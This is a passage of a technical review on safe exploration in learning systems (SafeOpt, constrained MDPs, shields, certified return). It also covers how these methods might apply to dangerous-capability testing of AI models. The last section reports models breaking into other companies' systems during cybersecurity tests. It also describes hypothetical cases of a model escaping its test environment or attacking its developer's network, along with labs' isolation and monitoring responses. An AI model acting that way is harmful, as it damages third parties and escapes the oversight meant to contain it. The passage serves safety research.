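- The agent knows a strictly safe policy. In the basic version it also knows that policy's expected cost, though Liu and colleagues describe a way to relax this.
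- Every episode starts afresh from the same distribution of states, so damage done in one episode cannot carry over to the next.
- The agent observes a noisy measurement of the cost at every step.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and the cost of a step has a known upper limit.

The slack affects how fast the agent can learn. In the main term of the bound, halving the slack doubles the reward that the agent may lose compared with the best policy. The formulas are also far too cautious for practical use. One small example has 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, with a budget of 2, a safe policy that costs 1 and a δ of 0.05. For a planned run of a billion episodes, the algorithm would have to repeat the safe policy at least 140 million times before trying anything else.

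Setting the budget to zero would rule out the rare disaster, because costs cannot be negative and so average zero only if no harm ever occurs. But the theorem would no longer apply, because it requires a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost is below the budget. The method therefore needs a budget that allows some expected harm in order to learn.

If the agent knows the cost of a strictly safe policy but not the policy itself, another algorithm by Liu and colleagues keeps the total excess cost below a fixed amount, however many episodes there are. This total lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, so an episode that goes 0.5 over the budget, followed by five that each stay 0.1 below it, counts as no excess. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) uses a stricter measure that adds up only the amounts over budget. Its algorithm for staying within the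 limits in every episode must be given a strictly safe policy. The paper argues that applications often have a "do-nothing" policy that serves this purpose, which is plausible for a parked robot, but an aircraft in flight can't safely do nothing.

*A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows that an algorithm that learns only from recorded data still cannot achieve zero constraint violation unless a strictly safe policy exists.

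Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that such results also assume a single step can do only limited harm. Suppose the safe policy causes no harm, no episode can cause more than 1 unit of harm, and the budget for expected harm is 0.1 units. The agent can then follow a completely unknown policy with a probability of 10% and stay within the budget. If the possible harm had no upper limit, even a tiny probability of trying the unknown policy could exceed the budget. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that always has a fallback because it can abstain at any time without penalty, but abstaining doesn't show the agent what would have happened if it had acted.

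Vignola and colleagues extend safe learning in CMDPs to robots whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Their algorithm samples many versions of the robot's dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within a tightened budget under all of them. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics, so a policy that is safe in every sample is also safe on the real robot. The method needs a bound on the RKHS norm of the initial model's error, and a policy that is safe by some margin under all dynamics this bound allows.

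The theory can require very many samples. For a robot with four state variables, a norm bound of 3 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives a minimum of nearly 200 million. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the formal guarantee does not hold with the smaller number.

### Being able to return

Both the zero-violation methods and SafeOpt assume that the experimenter can start again after each trial. Without resets, an agent can get stuck. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) compares an agent that avoids this to a skier who stays out of a valley with no lift back up. Most exploration algorithms at the time assumed ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually undo every mistake. This assumption fails for a robot helicopter, which cannot undo a crash.

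Moldovan and Abbeel therefore define safety as the ability to return. They call an exploration policy safe if, when someone recalls the agent at an unpredictable moment, a return policy can bring the agent home with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%.

This definition applies to whole policies rather than single states or actions, because safety can depend on how often the agent takes a risk. For example, if a bridge has a 2% chance of collapsing each time a robot crosses it, a robot that crosses twice has a 96% chance of getting home, but one that crosses twenty times has only a 67% chance. A single label of "safe" or "unsafe" for the bridge would therefore be wrong for one of these plans.

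The return policy must also rely only on what the agent knows. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a place with two possible ways back, only one of which works. Going there is unsafe because the agent does not know which one works, even though a way back certainly exists.

Planning with an average of the possible environments can hide this mistake. Suppose a manoeuvre either always brings the robot home or never does, and both possibilities are equally likely. The average model gives each attempt a 50% chance of success, so the robot seems to have a 99.9% chance of getting home at least once in ten attempts. The real chance stays at 50% however often it tries.

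Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead plan with the average model but subtract a penalty wherever the possible environments differ. This gives a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Policies that meet it are still safe, though the agent may explore less than it could. In simulations, the method handled grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

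Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined the requirement to return with SafeOpt's way of certifying settings. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. It admits a new state only if three conditions hold:

- the measurements so far certify that its safety value is at least h
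- the agent can reach it in one step from a state already admitted
- the agent can get back to the earlier set through certified states.

Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP then targets an uncertain potential expander, and it travels there by the shortest safe path. If assumptions like SafeOpt's hold and safe paths connect the states in the seed set, every state on the agent's path is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Given enough measurements, SafeMDP explores every state it can safely reach and return from, up to the chosen precision.

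Turchetta and colleagues tested their algorithm, SafeMDP, on a simulated Mars rover, using real terrain data for an area of 120 by 70 metres. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, so they set a cautious limit of 25 degrees. The area contained a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Driving downhill did not break the slope limit, so a version that ignored the need to return soon got stuck. A version that ignored the slope limit crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. SafeMDP avoided the crater and explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements. However, they used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, so the experiment shows that the approach can work but does not test the formal guarantee.

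### How a shield works

A shield instead separates safety from learning. It blocks or replaces any action that could lead the agent to break a stated rule. Alshiekh and colleagues show how to build one for a 100-litre hot water tank. An agent learns when to open and close the inlet valve so that the heater uses as little energy as possible. The agent is not told in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

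The level in the tank must always stay above 0 and below 100 litres. To limit wear, the valve must also keep its position for at least three seconds after each switch. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a language with symbols for "always" and "at the next step", so that a computer can check them.

In the abstract model of the tank, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and none flow in while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second. The model leaves out the heater because the rule doesn't depend on energy use. The model must include everything the real tank can do, though it may also include behaviour that the tank never shows.

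In this two-player game, the controller chooses the valve position, and an imaginary opponent chooses the flows within the model's ranges. The controller loses if the level ever reaches 0 or 100. A computer works backwards from these losing states, removing every state from which the opponent can force a loss. The results for the top of the tank, in whole litres, are as follows.

| Position of the valve | Highest level from which the controller can stay safe | Highest level one second later |
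|---|---|---|
| Open, free to close | 99 | 99, if the valve closes now |
| Open, locked for one more second | 97 | 99 |
| Open, locked for two more seconds | 95 | 97 |
| Closed, about to open | 93 | 95 |

The controller must therefore not open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though 94 litres is an acceptable level. Once the valve closes, the tank can lose up to 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the controller must not close it when the tank holds less than 4 litres. The full game has 602 states. The states that remain after the backward search form the winning region, from which the controller can keep to the rule forever.

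The shield allows only actions that keep the system in the winning region whatever the opponent does. If the shield comes before the agent, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. At 95 litres, with the valve closed but free to open, the only action on the list is to keep it closed. If the shield comes after the agent, the agent chooses freely and the shield overrides a decision to open the valve in this state. This arrangement works even with a finished policy that was never designed for a shield. The shield must stay in place after training because the learned policy may still include unsafe choices that the shield had always corrected.

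Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield never allows a breach as long as the environment behaves as the model permits. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only when that action would be dangerous in some environment consistent with the model. Neither proof depends on how the agent learns, so the agent can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

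A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while one without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. In a water tank simulation, shielded agents found the best policy much sooner than unshielded ones. In an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented rule violations without changing the agent's score. All the tests were simulations, and in the grid worlds the shield used an exact model of the environment, so the results provide little evidence about how hard it is to build a good enough model of a real environment.

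The guarantee holds only if the model is right. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, for example, the shield would still let the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow within three seconds. The shield isn't designed for such surprises, because the game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable.

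Newer shields relax the original requirements. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned model, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) aims for safety with a given probability instead of certainty.

### When no action has a certificate

A filter that relies on a learned model can reach a state where the model is too uncertain for the filter to certify any action as safe. Most methods then need a safe backup controller. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) shows how a system can sometimes do without one by experimenting before it reaches danger.

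Their method requires a known barrier function, which here measures how far the system is from the edge of the safe region. A Gaussian process estimates a range for how fast each possible action would change this distance. The filter normally allows only actions whose worst-case rate is acceptable, and the limit is stricter near the edge. If no action qualifies, the system tries the one with the best plausible rate, measures what happens and updates its model.

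Like GoSafe, the method allows experiments without a certificate, but it can still be safe because the system has time to learn before it reaches the edge of the safe region. For example, a system that is 2 metres from the edge and moves at most 1 metre per second has at least 2 seconds. If it needs at most 50 measurements to find a good action, one every 0.03 seconds is frequent enough. Capone and colleagues prove that the system stays safe with high probability if it starts far enough inside the region, takes measurements often enough, and every state has some action that moves it away from danger fast enough. The system does not need to know in advance which action that is. They tested the method in simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter, starting with no data about either.

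### What each method needs

The methods require different information before the first experiment. Those that learn from costs or safety measurements also need those measurements to be accurate. If a harm is never recorded as a cost, a Lagrangian algorithm will not raise its penalty weight in response, and OptPess-LP will not choose a more conservative policy.

| Method | What it must know beforehand | What it must observe | What it guarantees if the assumptions hold |
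|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt and its successors | Seed set, kernel, norm bound, usually a Lipschitz constant, safety limit | A noisy safety value for each query | With probability at least 1 − δ, no query falls below the limit |
| GoSafe | As for SafeOpt, plus conditions on the robot's dynamics | Safety values and the robot's state during each experiment | With high probability, the robot avoids failure and finds the best safe controller overall |
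| Lagrangian methods for CMDPs | The budget | Rewards and costs at each step | Typically, expected cost within the budget once learning has converged |
| Zero-violation methods for CMDPs | A strictly safe policy, an upper limit on cost per step, episodes that restart | Noisy rewards and costs at each step | With probability at least 1 − δ, expected cost within the budget in every episode |
| Sampled dynamics | A norm bound on the initial model's error, a policy safe by a margin under all models within it | The states that follow each action | With high probability, expected cost within the budget in every episode |
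| Return policies | A home state, probabilities for the possible environments | The state after each action | The agent can return home with a chosen probability |
| SafeMDP | Where each action leads, a connected seed set, kernel, norm bound, Lipschitz constant, safety limit | Noisy safety values of visited states | With probability at least 1 − δ, every visited state is safe and has a safe way back |
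| Learned barrier functions | Which states are unsafe, how regular the dynamics are | The states that follow each action | An upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state |
| Filters that explore when needed | A barrier function, a norm bound, a maximum speed, a start well inside the safe region | The current state and noisy measurements of how it changes | With probability at least 1 − δ, the system never leaves the safe region |
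| Shields in their original form | A formal rule, a model that includes everything the environment can do | Every part of the state that the rule and the model refer to | No breach of the rule |

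## Do the safety guarantees survive in practice?

SafeOpt's theorem applies to an algorithm that calculates its confidence intervals with a specific formula, but the programs that researchers ran on real and simulated robots mostly didn't use that formula. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the published implementations and concluded that, as far as they knew, every one had replaced the theorem's multiplier β with a rule of thumb. This was usually a constant, such as 2 for the first drone experiments and the SafeMDP rover, 3 for GoSafe, and 4 for an extension of GoSafe. According to the 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues, 2 or 3 is still the usual choice.

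Researchers use a constant of 2 or 3 to set the width of the confidence intervals because the proven formulas often give intervals so wide that the algorithm cannot certify any point outside the seed set as safe. The constant lets the algorithm explore, but the safety theorem no longer applies. The user also cannot find a good constant by trial and error, because the safety limit holds from the first query and a bad guess could cause the violation that the method is meant to prevent.

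### How often a fixed multiplier fails

Fiedler and colleagues tested how often the confidence bounds fail on artificial functions, whose true values they knew. They generated 100 random functions on the range from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set. They then checked whether the whole function lay within two standard deviations of the prediction.

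On average, the function left the interval somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the interval must have failed on most data sets for some functions and hardly ever for others. A user with one unknown function cannot tell which group it belongs to.

The test was demanding in that all the measurements came from between 0 and 1. Three quarters of the range contained no data, and a function with a norm of 10 can easily leave a two-standard-deviation interval there. A failed interval also does not always lead to a safety violation, because SafeOpt relies only on the lower bounds of settings in its safe set.

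The researchers therefore ran SafeOpt itself with β = 2. They set the safety limit slightly below each function's average value and supplied a correct Lipschitz constant, calculated from the function. On the worst of the 100 test functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included a violation. Across all 100, 3.95% of runs did, which is still poor for an algorithm meant to avoid any violations.

### An interval that a computer can calculate

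The first remedy is to put a proven multiplier back into the program. Older formulas for β depend on the most information that any t queries could give about the function, which is hard to calculate and makes the interval wider than necessary. Fiedler and colleagues instead used a bound that follows from a 2012 doctoral thesis, which machine learning researchers had largely overlooked. This bound replaces the worst case with a quantity that a computer can calculate from the settings already queried. They call SafeOpt with this multiplier Real-β-SafeOpt.

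With δ = 0.01 and the true norm of 10, Real-β-SafeOpt never violated the safety limit in a million runs, 10,000 on each of the 100 functions. But the researchers knew the true norm only because they had built the functions themselves. The table shows the results when they gave the algorithm other values. Each run had 20 queries. Final performance is the function's value at the setting the algorithm estimated to be best, on a scale where the safety limit is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

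| Multiplier | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Proven formula, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Proven formula, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Proven formula, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

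With an assumed norm of 2.5, the overall rate was 0.86%, but the rate on the worst function was more than 13 times the 1% that the theorem allows for each function separately. An assumed norm of 20 is safe but leaves the algorithm stuck at its starting point in two runs out of three. Even with the true norm, nearly a third of the runs never started.

The safety guarantee also depends on having the right kernel. In another experiment, the kernel's length scale was four times too long, so the algorithm modeled the function as varying more slowly than it did. Fiedler and colleagues report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but give 943 out of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be correct, because an average cannot exceed the worst case, but either is roughly ten times the permitted rate.

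### Why the norm is so hard to know

To avoid both errors, a user needs an upper bound on the RKHS norm that is high enough to be safe and low enough to be useful. Mathematicians understand this norm well and can write it in several ways, but Fiedler and colleagues could not find a realistic case where any of these ways let a user derive an upper bound from practical knowledge.

One family of formulas calculates the norm from the function's values at more and more points. With finitely many points, they give only a lower bound, because the function may bend sharply between two measurements. For some kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that counts rapid oscillations more heavily than slow ones. That helps explain what a large norm means, but to calculate the norm this way, an engineer would have to know how strongly an untested system's response oscillates at every frequency.

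The norm depends on the kernel as well as the function. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists exact norms for some simple functions under three kernels from the same family, each of which assumes a smoother function than the last. The norm of the wave sin(2πx) on the range from −1 to 1 is 4.5 under the first kernel, 21.2 under the second and 64.7 under the third. Long experience of a machine therefore gives an engineer no basis for judging whether a guess at the norm is cautious.

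Most uses of kernels in machine learning never meet this problem, because their algorithms, unlike SafeOpt, do not need the norm as an input.

### Relying only on a maximum slope

Fiedler and colleagues therefore designed a variant of SafeOpt whose safety does not depend on the norm. Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO) needs the Lipschitz constant L, which limits the function's slope, and a number E that no measurement error ever exceeds. After a reading y at setting x, it certifies every setting x′ for which

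y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Suppose the limit h is 1, L is 2 and E is 0.1. A reading of 1.9 means the true value at that setting is at least 1.8, so every setting within 0.4 of it is safe. This calculation doesn't use the Gaussian process. LoSBO uses the process only to choose which certified setting to query next, so a wrong kernel or a poor β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. If L and E are correct and the seeds are safe, the guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

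In the same experiments, LoSBO had no safety violations, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%, better than any version in the table. It explored less cautiously than Real-β-SafeOpt because it could use β = 2 to choose its queries without risking safety. It still outperformed Real-β-SafeOpt when the kernel's length scale was wrong, although both algorithms performed worse, especially when the length scale was too short.

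These results do not test LoSBO's own assumptions. The researchers calculated L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%, which no user could do with an unknown function, and the experiments with wrong inputs changed only the kernel. Given a correct L and E, the absence of violations follows from the proof. The experiments mainly show that the algorithm still explores well, which nobody has proved. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it would fail to explore on some unusual functions, though they never encountered one.

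Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so no noise bound E is certain to cover it. False alarms can occur even when E is correct, because a setting whose true value is just above the limit may give a reading below it. If such a reading triggers an emergency stop, the experiment is interrupted for a violation that never happened. The researchers recommend doubling E where false alarms matter, and did so in their experiments.

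Like SafeOpt, LoSBO has to check every point on a grid, which becomes too large with more than about three adjustable parameters. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the grid by searching within the certified distance around each past query. In one dimension it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt, and the researchers also ran it on test functions with up to ten dimensions.

### Where a maximum slope could come from

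Engineers can at least interpret a Lipschitz constant, which describes how sensitive a result is to changes in the settings. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physics or a detailed simulation, and leave practitioners to judge in each case whether the derived value is reliable. Stenger and colleagues make similar suggestions but warn that finding a valid bound is not trivial.

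Statisticians have developed methods for estimating L from experiments, but using them in safe exploration is circular, because every query must already be safe and the algorithm needs L to identify safe queries.

The earlier eight-setting SafeOpt example shows how this can go wrong. The true values at settings 0, 1 and 2 are 3.0, 2.7 and 2.4, so a user who knows only that these three are safe would see a drop of 0.3 per step. With L = 0.3 and a lower bound of 2.0 at setting 2, the algorithm would certify setting 7 as safe, because 2.0 − 5 × 0.3 = 0.5, which is above the limit of 0, but the true value there is −0.3. The function falls more steeply near the limit than near the seed, and no measurement near the seed could have revealed this.

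Measured slopes can show that a proposed L is too small (a drop of 0.7 per step would rule out L = 0.3), but never that it is large enough, because the function may be steepest in a region the user has not yet tested for fear that it is unsafe. Multiplying the steepest observed slope by a safety factor may be sensible, but someone still has to choose the factor without data from that region.

### What the failure probability covers

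The guarantees for SafeOpt and Real-β-SafeOpt include a failure probability δ, and a cautious user might hope to make up for doubtful assumptions by setting it very low. One of the formulas that Fiedler and colleagues review makes it easy to see what this would achieve:

β = B + R · √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where B is the bound on the norm, R is the scale of the noise and γ is the largest amount of information that the queries so far could have given. The failure probability appears only inside a logarithm, which itself sits under a square root. With R = 1 and γ = 10, the second term is 5.3 for δ = 0.05 and 7.0 for δ = 0.000001. The user gets a failure probability 50,000 times smaller for a noise term only a third larger. If B is 10, the whole multiplier rises by just 11%, from 15.3 to 17.0.

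Protection against unlucky measurement noise is therefore easy to obtain, but δ covers only that risk. The theorem treats the unknown function as fixed and bounds the probability that random measurement errors mislead the algorithm. Whatever the value of δ, the theorem does not apply if the norm bound is too low, the kernel is wrong, or a supposedly safe seed is unsafe.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that the norm bound is too low. The theorem limits the probability of a violation to δ only if the bound is high enough, so the user has to allow for a violation in every case where it is too low. The upper limit on the overall probability of a violation is then 14.5% with δ = 0.05 and just over 10% with δ = 0.000001. Lowering δ further cannot bring this limit below 10%.

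The real risk may be well below the ceiling, because a false assumption does not always cause harm. Most runs with the assumed norm of 2.5 stayed safe. But how often a false assumption causes harm depends on the unknown function, so the user cannot calculate a better figure. Raising B would make it less likely to be too low, but would also increase the multiplier sharply. In the same example, doubling B from 10 to 20 raises the multiplier at δ = 0.05 from 15.3 to 25.3, a far larger increase than lowering δ to one in a million caused.

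### Attempts to replace the assumptions

Several research groups have each tried to remove one of the doubtful inputs. Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm from samples. Their method starts with the function of smallest norm that passes through all the data points. Its norm is computable and never larger than the true one. As the points become denser, the calculated norm rises towards the true value, and for certain kernels a theorem describes how fast the gap closes. The method repeats the calculation on finer and finer grids, fits a curve to the results and uses the level where the curve flattens out as its estimate. A second version aims for an upper bound.

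Both versions were accurate on simple test functions. For sin(2πx) under the first kernel, the true norm is 4.49880, the first version's estimate was 4.49859 and the second version's supposed upper bound was 4.49873. The paper states that the second version always gave an upper bound, but this one was too low by 0.00007. A small safety factor would cover the error, but it illustrates a limitation that Wenzel and colleagues concede. The theorem describes ever finer grids, so applying it to a finite number of points is partly a heuristic.

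The larger obstacle is that the method requires noise-free values on a dense grid, with up to 513 points for one dimension and 6,561 for two in these tests, and assumes that querying all of them is safe. It also assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel demands. These conditions can hold when the function is itself a computer program. In one test, the researchers approximated a slow but reliable controller for a chemical reactor with a faster one. They could run the slow controller on a computer as often as they liked, and they found no point on a grid of 10,000 where the approximation error exceeded the bound based on their estimate. But if every query is a risky experiment, the method already needs the safe access that safe exploration is supposed to provide.

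*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* addresses the noise instead. Standard proofs assume that large measurement errors are very rare and that errors are equally large at every setting. Radar sensors and network delays, for example, can break these assumptions. The new method requires only that the user can simulate the noise. In each round, it simulates many errors and uses the largest as a bound on the real one. With one function to measure and the paper's tolerances, 71 simulated errors are enough in the first round and 171 in the 200th.

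In one simulation, the noise grew with the setting and occasionally produced large errors. The new algorithm stayed within the safety limit, but an algorithm that used the standard intervals and far too low a figure for the noise broke it. The new algorithm also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 rounds without a violation. But the paper's tolerances allow up to a 10% chance that the real error in a given round exceeds its bound, and the user must still know the norm. All the experiments used a norm of 1, which was exact for the artificial functions because the researchers had scaled them to fit, but was an assumption for the robot arm.

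An older proposal, *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, requires no knowledge of the safety function. The user chooses a tolerable share of unsafe queries, which must be greater than zero. The algorithm counts its violations and adjusts β as it runs. Each violation widens the intervals and makes the next choices more cautious, while safe queries gradually narrow the intervals again. If the count gets too high, β becomes infinite and the algorithm uses only the seed set until the share of unsafe queries is back within the user's limit.

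This method keeps the share of violations within the target for any safety function, however irregular, provided that the seeds are safe and the user learns after each query whether it was a violation. If the feedback is noisy, the target holds with a chosen probability, and the user needs to know how often large errors occur. In the paper's example, a company tests candidate drugs on patients and wants to limit how many of the drugs have side effects. With a 10% target, up to five of 50 candidates could be harmful. The algorithm adjusts its caution based on its own mistakes, so it suits problems in which the first few mistakes are tolerable.

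### Where the methods have worked

Despite these gaps, safe Bayesian optimization has worked well in practice. Stenger and colleagues list successful uses on drones, rotating drives, a Furuta pendulum and legged robots. One team also tuned a car's steering control with a Lipschitz-based algorithm. Many of these projects fixed the kernel's parameters in advance, because wrong values can be dangerous. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 project by Wischnewski and others, who reported safety violations caused by wrong values.

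One would expect a good record even without a valid guarantee. In the experiments with β = 2 described above, 96% of runs had no violations. If a real machine behaved like the average test function, ten runs in a row would all be free of violations about two times in three. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that, in practice, these algorithms behave cautiously but do not enforce a hard limit.

Caution is often enough in robotics, where an operator or an automatic safety system can stop a run that looks dangerous and a crash may only spoil that run. Some tuning methods allow crashes and continue, either giving each crashed run a poor score or training a model to predict which settings will crash. The safety limit may also be well short of real danger. In the first drone experiments, the limit was a minimum level of performance, so a controller slightly below it would have flown badly but might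 not have crashed.

The spinal stimulation experiments with a paralysed patient came closer to a hard limit, and the researchers reported no unsafe pattern in 564 trials. The trials were not independent, but even if they had been, the true rate could still have been about one unsafe trial in 190. Showing from experience alone that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million trials without a violation.

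## What would the inputs, the safety limit and the safe start be in a test of an AI model?

An engineer who tunes a drone with SafeOpt has to decide what counts as a setting, how to measure safety, how low that measurement may fall and which setting to try first. Evaluators testing an AI model this way would have to make the same decisions, but the answers would be less obvious.

They would also have to count a test as violating the safety limit only if the test itself does harm, for example if the model attacks a real company. Discovering that the model is capable of something dangerous would be unwelcome but not a violation, because the test is meant to find that out.

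A test by OpenAI shows the difference between a result and a violation. In the summer of 2026, the company measured how well an unreleased model, Astra, could write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) during the evaluation. OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers. The discovery was a result of the test, but it would have become a violation if Astra had used the flaws against someone's computer or an outsider had stolen the exploits.

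Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* mentions that by August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. These break-ins would violate any reasonable safety limit, whatever the tests revealed about the models' skill.

Treating a dangerous finding as a violation would defeat the purpose of testing. A safe exploration algorithm avoids every experiment that might be a violation, so it would avoid the tests most likely to reveal a dangerous capability.

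### Three ways to choose the input

The input could be the next model to train, the conditions under which evaluators test a fixed model, or the tasks they give it. In each case the safety quantity falls as harm rises, so the limit h marks the most harm anyone will accept.

| | Models as input | Test conditions as input | Tasks as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting | The next model to train | Tools, network access, number of agents, duration, safeguards on or off | One task, for a fixed model under fixed conditions |
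| Distance | Difference in computing power, data or training method | Size and number of changes in the conditions | Difference in subject, difficulty or severity |
| Safety quantity | Falls with harm from training, testing and storing the model | Falls with harm from a test run under those conditions | Falls with harm from an attempt at the task |
| Safety limit | Most harm acceptable from developing one model | Most harm acceptable from one run | Most harm acceptable from one attempt |
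| Seed set | Earlier models that caused no severe harm | Fully isolated tests | Tasks that would be harmless even if the model succeeded |
| Example of a violation | The model attacks the developer's network during training | The model escapes the test environment and enters a company's server | A test participant leaves with instructions for making a weapon |

Test conditions fit the method best as inputs, because evaluators can choose them freely, repeat a run, and return to a more cautious setting after a worrying result. Models fit worst, because each query is expensive and cannot be withdrawn in the same way.

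Tasks are easy to produce in large numbers, but a task does not determine what the model will do. By contrast, when SafeOpt queries a setting, it gets a result for that exact setting. OpenAI's exploit test used flaws that were already public, but Astra brought in two that were not. An evaluator who had certified the task as harmless because its flaws were public would not have accounted for those two.

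No published work appears to apply safe Bayesian optimization to dangerous capability evaluations, although a small or recent application could easily have gone unnoticed. Work on safe exploration continues in other fields, such as the control of nonlinear processes. In one benchmark in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), the certified region grew by about 28% over 12 rounds without a violation.

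The nearest formal work on AI tests has no safety limit. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, rank tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, on a single scale. A model has a true level of danger, y. Tests for anything more severe than y fail, while tests at or below y may or may not succeed. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeds. The sensitivity r describes how well the tests cover each part of the scale. If r is constant, the probability of missing a threshold y* that the model has already passed is

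exp(−r · (y − y*)).

The tests are most likely to misjudge models near the threshold. With a sensitivity of 1, they miss a model two levels above the threshold 14% of the time and a model 0.2 levels above it 82% of the time. They would have to be ten times as sensitive to miss the second model only 14% of the time.

Bova and colleagues leave out the harm that dangerous systems can do, so a severe test is no riskier than a mild one in their model. They advise evaluators to divide their effort between tests near the current estimate and tests for much more severe dangers, which limits the delay in noticing that an AI model has crossed a threshold. SafeOpt would instead start with the mildest tasks and allow a severe one only after results on milder ones had certified it as safe.

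### When the hazard comes before the measurement

In the drone experiments, the risk and the measurement occurred within the same five seconds. If the input is the next model, things can go wrong during training, before the first measurement, because developers have to train the model before they can test it.

This matters in practice because a model may run code and use tools during reinforcement learning, so it can already act on other computer systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*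 (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that training a powerful model with the wrong goals, or using it inside the company, could itself lead to a catastrophic loss of control, in which case tests after training would come too late.

A second difference is that the risk can continue after the measurement. The drone lands and the engineer enters a new pair of gains, but a trained model still exists after a bad result, as a file that someone could steal or misuse.

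OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety policy, partly takes the problem into account. A model that reaches the lower of its two capability thresholds, High, must have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the upper one, Critical, must have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But a developer normally learns from tests that a model is at Critical, after much of the development has taken place, so it must predict the test result to have the safeguards ready in time.

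OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra after the first worrying results, whereas SafeOpt would have required each test to be certified as safe before it was run. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and a pause in all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

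Developers can shorten the gap by pausing training at intervals to test the unfinished model. Many safety policies already provide for tests during training, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organization that evaluates AI models. Each stretch of training between tests then becomes a smaller query. The hazard still arises before the measurement, but the model changes less between tests, which helps if capability grows smoothly enough to predict from one test to the next.

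### Certifying "not yet" without finding the crossing point

A developer usually wants to know whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and ideally at what point in a series of models the capability crosses it. This task is called level-set estimation, and its aim is to sort all settings by whether an unknown function is above or below a threshold.

*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (2013) uses the example of a boat that maps an algal bloom by measuring chlorophyll at different points in a lake. Its algorithm, LSE, keeps a confidence interval for each location, as SafeOpt does. LSE labels a location as part of the bloom if the whole interval lies above the threshold, and as clear if the whole interval lies below it, with a small tolerance in both cases. It then measures the most ambiguous of the remaining locations, where ambiguity is the distance from the threshold to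 the nearer end of the interval. With a threshold of 1, an interval from 0.6 to 1.4 has an ambiguity of 0.4. A wider interval from 0.9 to 2.5 has an ambiguity of only 0.1, because that location is very probably in the bloom.

LSE therefore measures on both sides of the threshold and close to it. This is harmless when sampling a lake, but if a measurement on the wrong side is itself a violation, LSE will cause violations. Sui and colleagues rejected level-set methods for this reason when they designed SafeOpt.

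In the earlier example with settings 0 to 7, SafeOpt stopped at setting 5 and left settings 6 and 7 undecided. LSE would have queried both and found that the function crosses the limit of 0 between them.

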